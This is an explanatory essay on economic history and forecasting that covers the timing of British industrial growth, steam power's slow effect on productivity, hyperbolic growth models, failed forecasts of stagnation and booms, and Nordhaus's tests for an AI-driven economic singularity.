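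*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) found that English wages rose when plague killed much of the population and fell as the population recovered. In 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

Coal weakened the link between land and output. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1% more land would have raised English output by about 0.54% before 1760, but by only about 0.29% in 1860. Malthus and Ricardo extrapolated from a relationship that had held for centuries but was weakening as they wrote.

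Some contemporaries recognised how fast industry was growing or expected progress to continue. Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate and statistician, wrote in 1814 that British manufacturing had advanced at an unbelievable pace over the previous thirty years. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay imagined the British Isles in 1930 with fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed, travelling by rail and owning machines that nobody had yet invented. He expected many readers to think him insane. His population figure was close to the actual 1931 total of about 49 million, but he was wrong to expect farms on top of Ben Nevis. He based his forecast mostly on the fact that conditions had been improving for a long time.

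### How fast did Britain grow?

Revised estimates suggest that British growth accelerated more gradually than historians once thought. In 1981 Charles Feinstein put TFP growth at 0.2% a year before 1800 and 1.3% from 1800 to 1830. But Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts were already lowering estimates of British growth, partly because earlier indices had given too much weight to cotton, which grew unusually fast. Their lower estimates implied that Britain was richer before the Industrial Revolution than previously thought.

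Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these revised figures, in percent a year:

| Period | GDP growth | Due to capital | Due to labour | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 1831–73 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Most of the growth before 1831 came from more workers and more capital. An economist with perfect national accounts would have seen total factor productivity growing by about 0.3% a year after half a century of famous inventions.

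Later research has mostly supported this picture. Crafts found that industrial labour productivity had grown faster than scholars believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Broadberry (2010) estimated output from 1700 to 1870, and the results broadly agreed with the revised growth rates. Historians could then test annual GDP for breaks, whereas before they could test only industrial output.

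Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight-line trends to annual GDP per person from 1270 to 1913. They allowed for a one-off rise of 36% at the Black Death, which left far fewer people sharing the same land.

| Period | Trend growth of GDP per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% a year | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68 to 1.00 |
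| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97 to 1.09 |

On these figures, income per person grew slowly through most of the period that textbooks call the Industrial Revolution. The narrow intervals overstate the certainty of the results, because Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from historians' accounts. An earlier study used much the same data, extended to 2011, and allowed exactly two breaks, which it dated to 1582 and 1853.

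Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend change gradually. Its standard errors were about 0.8 percentage points, and no two periods differed significantly at the usual level. They preferred straight-line trends, arguing that the gradual method would wrongly suggest that growth might not have been positive even in the nineteenth century.

The date of the break also depends on what one measures. Crafts and Mills date the break in total GDP growth to 1781, when it rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. Industrial output growth rose in the same year, from 0.67% to 2.66%. Growth in income per person accelerated forty years later, because the population was also growing fast. Colquhoun, who was watching the factories, placed the change in about the right decade.

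Wages would have been a poor guide to future growth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was growing, because population growth held them down. Real wages were among the best-recorded figures of the period, and they gave Malthus little reason to change his mind.

Bouscasse and colleagues used wages and population to estimate productivity back to 1250. They started from a simple equation in logarithms:

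real wage = constant + productivity − α × population

α measures how much extra workers lower wages when land is fixed. The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because it cut the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, so a 10% smaller population would raise wages by about 7%. Any wage change that population cannot explain then counts as a change in productivity.

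"When Did Growth Begin?" estimates that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The nineteenth-century estimate depends heavily on the model. A simple equation gives 19% a decade after 1810. Adding capital reduces this to 16%, and also allowing land to become less important reduces it to 5%.

The dates are uncertain as well. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that one break came in 1810 and estimated only the date of the earlier one. In the simple model, 1600 was the most likely date, but there was a 27% chance that growth began after 1680. Their 2023 draft had put growth at 3% a decade from 1600 and 6% a decade from 1770. Even with six centuries of data and modern statistical methods, economists still cannot agree to within a generation on when growth accelerated.

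### Steam's small early contribution

Steam power was the most visible new technology of the period, but it barely affected national productivity for decades. Crafts calculated its contribution with a method that economists had recently used for computers. He multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income earned from steam engines, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. For the years from 1830, he also included railways. The table gives the contributions to annual labour productivity growth, in percentage points.

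| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. But income from steam engines was only about 0.4% of national income, so by standard growth accounting the added steam power contributed about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker (3.9 × 0.004). Even in 1830, water wheels supplied as much power as steam, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock.

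Early engines used too much coal to be worth installing in most places. In Lancashire's textile mills, a unit of steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. By 1870 high-pressure engines had cut the cost by about 60%. In a draft, Crafts put the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about eighty years, twice as long as for electricity in the United States. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version, put it at about a hundred.

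These figures leave out benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Before 1850 these benefits were probably small, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been larger later in the century, which would make the delay look even longer.

Someone who counted steam engines in 1830 would have seen that their horsepower had more than quadrupled over the previous thirty years. This was good evidence that steam was spreading, but not of how much it would eventually add to national income. Steam never added as much to productivity growth as information technology did in America between 1974 and 1990. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year in that period, when Solow could not find computers in the productivity statistics.

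### How long would a test have taken?

Suppose a statistician in the 1820s had received accurate GDP figures every year. The formula used earlier for modern productivity, n = 7.84 × (σ/δ)², gives the years of data needed to reliably detect a shift of δ in the growth rate when annual noise is independent and has standard deviation σ. It assumes the statistician knows the old growth rate and the date of the break.

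Crafts and Mills estimate that growth in GDP per person rose by 0.76 percentage points in 1822. Their model leaves annual movements of about 5.5% unexplained. Given those figures, a statistician would have needed about 410 years of data to detect the change.

That estimate is probably far too long, because the 5.5% is an average over more than six centuries and the nineteenth-century economy may well have been steadier than the medieval one. The table also shows the wait at lower noise levels, down to the 1.5 points typical of modern American productivity.

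| Annual noise | GDP per person, 1822 (shift of 0.76 points) | Total GDP, 1781 (shift of 1.44 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 points | 411 years | 114 years |
| 3 points | 122 years | 34 years |
| 1.5 points | 31 years | 9 years |

The formula also treats every shock as permanent, so output never recovers from a bad harvest. But Crafts and Mills found that output returned to its trend fairly quickly. In their model, output typically strays about 7% from the trend, and this deviation doesn't grow over time, while faster growth keeps widening the gap from the old path. Twenty years after 1822, that gap would have been about 16%. A test designed for this kind of data would have had an 80% chance of detecting the break after roughly twenty years, even with the full 5.5% noise.

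A statistician could thus have recognised the new trend in the early 1840s, before Mill published his book, if they already knew the old path, the date of the break and how quickly output recovers from shocks. Crafts and Mills estimated these from centuries of figures, and their estimates are still uncertain.

The productivity estimates suggest a similar wait. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred model, productivity growth per decade rose by 3 percentage points. Their simple model puts lasting random changes at about 2% a decade, which would imply a wait of 35 years. Temporary disturbances were about twice as large and would make the wait longer.

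### Had growth been accelerating for millennia?

Some economists think a forecaster who looked further back in history could have done better. They argue that growth had been speeding up since prehistory, so industrialisation continued that pattern.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the best-known version. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. More people then means faster technical progress:

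growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the average person's research productivity. Kremer also assumed, like Malthus, that population grows until income falls back to a fixed level. Better technology therefore supports more people, and

growth rate of population = (g × population) / (1 − α)

In this model α is labour's share of output and 1 − α is land's. If land's share is one-third, population grows three times as fast as technology. Because the growth rate rises with population, growth keeps accelerating, and the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date, as Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had pointed out in 1960.

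Kremer's figures fit this roughly until the 1960s:

| Year | World population | Annual growth over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 million | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 million | 1.8% |

He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology and population grew faster in those with larger initial populations. This evidence is useful because it does not rely on a single worldwide trend.

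*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In its model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, with random shocks that affect later growth. Average growth is constant if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. When the model is projected forward from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman regards infinite output as impossible but takes the result as a sign that very large changes could happen.

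Roodman tested whether his model would have anticipated industrialisation. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The model also underpredicted output in 1870 and 1913, even after he had added the earlier figures. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had probably broken with the past. His model would still have been a better guide than Ricardo's prediction of a stationary state, since it predicted that growth would accelerate.

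The Slate Star Codex blog essay *1960* goes further, claiming that an ancient Egyptian with modern methods could have projected that output would become infinite around the early twenty-first century. Roodman's simulations count against this. With the same starting point and equation, one simulated history takes off by 3000 BC and others have not taken off by AD 5000. Even if the model is right, a forecaster in ancient Egypt could not have known the date to within a thousand years.

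The ancient population figures may also be too unreliable to show any pattern. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. The economist Bradford DeLong warned, in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, that authorities may agree on population estimates that are wrong.

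An error in the population estimates could account for the apparent acceleration in growth. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.06% from then to 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the later rate falls to about 0.03% and the acceleration disappears. English data can't show whether growth accelerated either, because Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, a rate that Bouscasse and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

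Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that bad data should make people less certain of both theories. He thought continuous acceleration was the simpler explanation, since the alternative requires a separate growth rate for each era and still fits the figures after 1500 badly. In the same discussion, Roodman objected to judging such models by how well their curves seem to match history, because anyone can draw a curve through past data and call the gaps random error. He said a fair test has to specify how large the errors should be and check that they don't all fall on the same side for long periods. His own model had failed that test for the nineteenth century, and he accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes.

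A gradual process can also produce what looks like a sudden break. In the model in Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, living standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise dramatically, even though technology and population had been growing throughout. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post, models based on new ideas predict accelerating growth only while higher output leads to more people. This stopped happening as richer families had fewer children, which could explain why growth has not accelerated since about 1880.

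A forecaster in 1700 who believed in sudden revolutions would have had no better idea of when the Industrial Revolution would begin. The only comparable event was the spread of farming thousands of years earlier, and one example isn't enough to estimate the time between such events.

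## Have people who predicted breaks done any better?

Forecasters who assume the trend will continue miss every break, while people who predict breaks may catch some but also raise false alarms, which are harder to count. An and colleagues could count false alarms about recessions because forecasters publish a growth forecast for every country and year. Nobody keeps a similar record of predicted changes in trend growth, so we can learn from the famous failures how such predictions go wrong, but not how often.

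### The stagnation that never came

In December 1938 Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, told the American Economic Association that the United States faced "secular stagnation", a lasting shortage of investment. He thought firms invested mainly because of new inventions, new territory and a growing population. The frontier had closed, and population growth had roughly halved since the 1920s. If firms invested less than households wanted to save, he argued, recoveries would be weak and depressions long.

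Hansen was extrapolating from the Depression. The American population grew by 9 million in the 1930s, but by 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s, while labour productivity grew by about 3% a year. In his defence, he expected stagnation only if the government did not spend enough to make up for weak private investment, and federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1939 to about 17% in the mid-1950s. But private investment recovered too, which his theory gave little reason to expect.

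Government economists made a similar mistake in August 1945, when they warned that unemployment might reach 8 million by the following spring. It averaged about 2.3 million in 1946. Lawrence Klein, later a pioneer of large forecasting models, wrote a post-mortem that year. Forecasters had estimated consumer spending from its prewar relationship to income, but households had saved heavily during the war, when there were few cars or new houses to buy, and they spent more freely once it ended. Output did fall sharply as the government stopped buying weapons, but civilian employers hired most of the returning soldiers.

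### Infinite population by November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, forecast in the journal *Science* that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

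On this curve, population doubles each time roughly half the remaining years pass. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years. But the curve was a serious forecast and did well for three decades. The table compares its predictions with actual world population, in billions.

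| Year | Curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still slightly ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

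The growth rate had fallen below the curve's much earlier. By 1987 the curve implied growth of 2.5% a year, but population was growing by only about 1.8%, down from 2.0% in the 1960s. Population was still above the curve only because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s and early 1970s. Anyone who checked the forecast against total population would have noticed the failure more than a decade late.

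Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people in larger populations cooperate better and so overcome shortages of food and land. They were right that food production would keep up. They also discussed smaller families, but thought governments would have to bring them about, for example by heavily taxing parents with more than two children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

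The three authors calculated that, with the same formula, Charlemagne could have dated the event to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. Each margin is roughly 15% to 25% of the time then remaining and is valid only if the curve is correct.

A recent model of self-improving AI has the same property. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that improvements arrive at random times and that each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. It proves that uncertainty about the date of an explosion does not shrink relative to the expected wait, even for a forecaster who knows the model exactly. If the typical error is 20% of the expected wait, it is two years when the expected wait is ten years and about ten weeks when it is one year. If the forecaster is unsure how strongly improvements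 speed one another up, very long waits can be likely enough to make the average wait infinite, even if an explosion is certain to come eventually.

Other forecasters have also relied on the shape of a curve. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams used the doubling of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They also describe the opposite mistake by Theodore Modis, who argues that growth usually levels off in an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92%.

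### Booms mistaken for trends

Fast growth is often temporary, so anyone who projects a boom decades ahead is in effect predicting that the average has risen for good.

In a 1967 book about the year 2000, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made "surprise-free" projections that carried most postwar trends forward for a third of a century, including very fast growth in Japan. The American slowdown began six years later, and Japan's began even sooner. Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, date the end of Japan's 9% growth in output per person to 1970, after which growth averaged 3.4%.

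They list other failures of this kind. In 1961, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. The World Bank published a report on Romania's economic miracle in 1979. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then did not grow at all for 22 years, which nobody predicted in 1980.

American forecasters repeated the mistake after the boom of the 1990s. They were slow to recognise the acceleration, then expected it to last. Some still expected this in late 2006, after it had probably ended.

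### How often does growth accelerate?

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched for accelerations systematically, which avoids relying on famous examples. They counted an acceleration when a country met three conditions:

- output per person grew by at least 3.5% a year over eight years
- growth was at least 2 percentage points faster than in the preceding period of the same length
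- output ended above its previous peak, to exclude simple recoveries

They found 83 growth accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. Sixty countries had at least one, and a typical country had about a 25% chance of one in any decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, enough to leave output almost 40% higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

Many of these accelerations were not lasting breaks. Of the 69 that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for long enough, 32 were followed by growth below 2% a year over roughly the next decade, and in half of those 32, output per person fell. The list of accelerations includes the United States in 1961, when growth rose from 0.9% to 3.9% a year, although American productivity growth was about to slow.

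Some of the accelerations may not have happened. The largest on the list is Haiti's in 1990, where growth is listed as rising from −2.3% to 12.7% a year. In World Bank data for the same period, it fell from −1.4% to −5.0%. Hausmann and colleagues could check 56 episodes against the World Bank's figures and found 46 of them there, though not always in the same year. A later replication found that only 45 of the original 83 were robust in two updated datasets.

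Hausmann and colleagues then tested whether standard causes of growth could have predicted the accelerations. The middle column of the table gives the share of accelerations that each cause preceded or accompanied, and the last column gives the share of each cause's occurrences that preceded or accompanied an acceleration. A favourable trade shock is an unusually large rise in a country's export prices relative to its import prices.

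| Warning sign | Accelerations with the sign | Signs with an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Change of political regime | 50.6% | 13.6% |
| Favourable trade shock | 27.5% | 5.1% |

A forecaster who predicted a growth acceleration after every change of regime would have caught about half of all accelerations, but about 86% of the predictions would have been false alarms. Predicting accelerations after economic reforms instead would have produced slightly fewer false alarms but missed six out of seven accelerations.

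Combining the signs in a statistical model helped little. The model gave accelerations that happened an average probability of 10%, compared with 6.6% across all cases. Hausmann and colleagues fitted the model to the same accelerations it was meant to predict, so someone forecasting them in advance would probably have done worse.

They were better at distinguishing accelerations that lasted from those that faded. Economic reform made a lasting acceleration more likely, whereas trade shocks and financial liberalisation mostly preceded temporary ones. Even so, only 9% of reforms led to a lasting acceleration. The replication found some support for the link with reform, but none for the idea that favourable trade shocks cause accelerations.

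### Fast growth rarely lasts

Pritchett and Summers asked how much a country's growth in one decade reveals about the next. They found a weak relationship, which they summarised with an equation of this kind:

growth next decade = average + b × (growth this decade − average)

The value of b would be 1 if growth persisted completely and 0 if past growth contained no information about future growth. Their estimates are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. If the world average is 2% a year and b is 0.3, the prediction for a country growing by 9% a year is about 4.1% a year over the next decade. This tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones is called regression to the mean.

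Very fast growth can slow without any particular cause, because it usually reflects some temporary luck as well as lasting strengths, and the luck tends to run out. Pritchett and Summers were much more confident that Chinese growth would slow than they were about why or when.

They found 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. Half of these had lasted nine years or less. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%.

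In 2013 they used their equations, with an adjustment for income, to forecast that output per person would grow by 5.0% a year in China and 4.2% in India over the next decade. Recent growth had been 9.7% and 6.0%. On official figures, growth then averaged roughly 5.5% in China and 5% in India, so both forecasts were somewhat too low, but closer than extrapolating recent growth would have been. The IMF's forecast for China over a shorter period, 6.5% a year from 2014 to 2018, was almost exactly right, so expert judgement can improve on a mechanical rule.

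Extrapolation works well for countries that are close to the average. Pritchett (2016), in *Institutions, growth accelerations and growth collapses*, found that extrapolating Denmark's growth from 1890 to 1901 predicts its income in 2003 to within 3%. Danish growth averaged about 1.9% a year both from 1890 to 1901 and over the long run. A forecaster who ignored every possible break would have predicted Denmark's income accurately over that century, despite the Depression and two world wars.

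### Why a shift in the average does so much damage

The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements argued in the late 1990s that unforeseen shifts in the average are the main cause of forecast failure. Other flaws in a model do less harm because the errors they cause tend to cancel. Suppose growth tends to return to an average of μ:

growth this year = μ + ρ × (growth last year − μ) + noise

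Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's deviation from the average that carries over. If ρ changes and forecasters don't notice, their error each year is the change in ρ multiplied by last year's deviation. Those deviations are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the errors average about zero.

If the average itself moves from μ to μ*, the errors do not cancel. Forecasters who still use the old average will be wrong each year by

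(1 − ρ) × (μ* − μ)

plus noise. With a ρ of 0.3 and a rise in the average from 2% to 3.5%, forecasts for the next year will be about 1 point too low on average, and forecasts for several years ahead almost 1.5 points too low. American forecasts in the late 1990s had this pattern of repeated errors in one direction, and so did British productivity forecasts after 2010, although those were too high.

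Hendry and Clements suggested methods that adapt quickly after a shift. For example, forecasters can add their latest error to the next forecast, or assume that growth will repeat last year's figure. These methods make forecasts noisier. The table gives the typical error of two simple methods when annual noise is 1.5 points and none of it carries over to the next year.

| Shift in the average | Keep the old average | Repeat last year's growth |
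|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 8 points | 8.1 points | 2.1 points |

After a break of typical U.S. size, forecasting last year's growth rate is no more accurate than forecasting the old average, and it is less accurate in years without a break. It is far more accurate after a very large break, but like any rule based on past growth, it cannot predict one.

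### What does a record of misses justify?

People who expect a dramatic change in growth can point out that experts missed earlier ones. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of no change, but it doesn't favor one prediction of change over another. Alvin Hansen could have said in 1938 that economists had failed to foresee the Depression, and he would still have been wrong about the next thirty years.

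Missed breaks justify wider forecast ranges. The United States has had three breaks in productivity growth in about eighty years, which suggests roughly a 30% chance of another in any given decade. Suppose the next break is equally likely to raise or lower growth by 1.5 percentage points and could come in any year. Ordinary noise makes average productivity growth over ten years uncertain by about 0.5 points. Allowing for a break raises this to about 0.7 points, so the range should be about 40% wider around the same central forecast.

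CBO's ranges already include some allowance of this kind, because they reflect the breaks it missed. Ranges estimated from a quiet period do not.

Past breaks are little help in predicting the direction of the next one. Two of the three American breaks were slowdowns and one was an acceleration, but three breaks are too few to establish a tendency. Regression to the mean helps predict the direction only when growth is unusually fast or slow. It was a good reason to expect a slowdown in China in 2013, but it gives little reason to expect a change in either direction in America, where output per person has long grown by about 2% a year, close to the world average.

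Forecasters' past misses also don't make growth of 20% a year likely. The American breaks were shifts of one or two percentage points, and a rise from 2% to 20% would be about twelve times as large. Poorer countries have had bigger accelerations, but mostly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which the richest countries cannot do. Even then, no country in either study kept up growth of 13% a year for eight years, and the highest figure, for Haiti, is doubtful.

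The data cover some 3,000 country-years and include no case of 20% growth. This is good evidence that trade booms, reforms and changes of government do not cause growth that fast. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that could replace human labour, including that of researchers, because no country in the data had one.

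## What do tests for an economic singularity measure, and what have they found?

William Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as growth that keeps accelerating as information technology replaces other inputs. With no past cases to study, he built a model of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), worked out which statistics should change as a singularity approaches, and checked whether they were changing in the United States. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

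He set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, which doubles output in less than four years. Some AI researchers use a similar standard. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by about 20% to 30% a year.

### Why better computers need not mean faster growth

In a detailed draft of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. The economy did not grow any faster as a result. He argued that this was because consumers also need food and housing, and producing anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect of better computers on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs.

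The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers switch towards something when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, they buy so much more of the cheaper item that its share of their spending grows, and if it is below one, that share shrinks.

Nordhaus first applied this to consumers. Suppose an economy produces computing services, where productivity grows by 10% a year, and handicrafts, where it doesn't grow at all. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, spending shifts to computing and growth in total consumption rises towards 10%. If it is below one, spending shifts to handicrafts and growth falls towards zero, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In either case, growth can't exceed the rate in the fastest-growing sector, so consumer demand alone can't produce a singularity.

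American consumers have behaved slightly more like the unfavourable case. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in up to 89 categories since 1929 and found that the categories with the fastest price declines tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This reduced growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. From 1990 to 2013, categories with faster price declines tended to gain share instead, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

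### How the model produces a singularity

In Nordhaus's model, growth can rise without limit only through production. Firms make output (Y) from labour (L) and information capital (K), and technology (A) determines how effective each unit of capital is:

Y = F(A × K, L)

A × K is effective capital. Labour grows at a constant rate n and technology at a constant rate h, and technology improves only capital. People save a fixed share s of output and invest it, while a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year:

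growth of K = s × (Y/K) − δ

Output then grows according to a version of the growth-accounting formula:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

Here α is the capital share, which equals capital's contribution to output if markets are competitive. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant, the capital share depends on effective capital per worker:

capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (A × K ÷ L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

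Effective capital per worker keeps growing, so σ determines whether the capital share rises or falls. The share rises towards 100% if σ is above one, because the exponent is then positive, and falls towards zero if σ is below one, because the exponent is then negative. The table shows how the capital share changes from one-third for three values of σ.

| Effective capital per worker | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
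|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times higher | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| 1,000 times higher | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| 100,000 times higher | 3% | 33% | 83% |

When σ is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck. As α approaches zero, output growth falls to n, the growth rate of the labour force, so output per worker stops growing however quickly computers improve.

When σ equals one, growth settles at a constant rate of n + h × α/(1 − α). If the capital share (α) is one-third and technology improves by 10% a year (h), output per worker grows by 5% a year.

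With σ above one, labour matters less and less. Once α is close to one, output is almost proportional to effective capital:

Y ≈ c × A × K

where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital is then c × A, which rises by h every year. Since people invest a fixed share of output, the capital stock grows faster each year too, and

growth of Y ≈ h + s × c × A − δ

The level of technology, A, grows exponentially, so the growth rate of output has no upper limit. Suppose the economy has reached this stage, with a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5%, technology improving by 10% a year and annual output equal to 0.4 times the capital stock. At first, capital grows by 3% a year and output by 13%. Output is growing by about 26% a year after ten years and about 60% after twenty.

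Growth accelerates because capital produces output, some of which becomes more capital, and each new unit of capital is more productive than the last. This happens even though technology improves at a constant rate, and it doesn't require machines to design better machines.

Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, technology improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year when the capital share reached about 80%, and it exceeded 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years. The acceleration would take much longer if effective capital grew more slowly.

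Workers do well in this simulation, even though their share of income falls towards zero. Wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, or 80% as fast when σ is 1.25, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year.

In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that computers would be able to do anything a person could, but he did not expect productivity growth to speed up greatly. According to Nordhaus, Simon wrongly assumed that capital's share of income would stay almost constant.

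### The six tests

Nordhaus tested six predictions on American data.

| Prediction | Data | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1890–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital share is rising | 1948–2015 | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | 1960–2012 | Negative | None |
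| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Positive | More than a century away |
| Official statistics are hiding fast productivity growth | 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

These periods and the figures below are from the 2017 draft. The published article has the same six tests, and its data probably changed little. The files deposited with it, Nordhaus's *Data and Code* (2021), include productivity data he last modified in 2019, but the capital-stock file dates from June 2014 and the simulation from 2016. The wording became more cautious. In the published introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

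Earlier estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour ranged from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 in an international study. Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08 for 1948–2014 and 1.19 for the years since 1965, assuming that technical progress favoured neither input. When he allowed for a steady bias, the estimate for the whole period fell to between 0.66 and 0.75. These lower estimates imply stagnation, and they seem more relevant to his model, which assumes that all progress improves capital. But the evidence is too imprecise to settle the question.

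Nordhaus also estimated elasticities for information capital alone, by comparing changes in its share of the capital stock with changes in its relative price. For information-processing equipment, the estimate was 1.57 for 1929–2015 but 0.71 for 2000–15. The estimate for software was still above one in the later period, at 1.25.

Total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and then slowed, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Rising productivity growth can have many causes, so it would have been weak evidence for a singularity, but the model can't produce a singularity without it.

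The capital share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000. At the faster pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Growth passed 20% in the simulation when the capital share reached that level. Nordhaus extended the trend in a straight line, but in his model the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows steadily, not the capital share itself. Starting from a capital share of about 40% and extending the recent growth in that ratio gives almost the same date.

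The rise in the capital share may have little to do with computers. Nordhaus counted all income except employees' pay as capital income, so his measure included housing income, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. He thought his figures probably overstated the increase.

Nordhaus expected a singularity to make the quality-adjusted capital stock rise ever faster relative to output. The ratio fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Software and computers rose relative to output, though more slowly after 2000 than before, but they were too small a part of the capital stock to raise the overall ratio.

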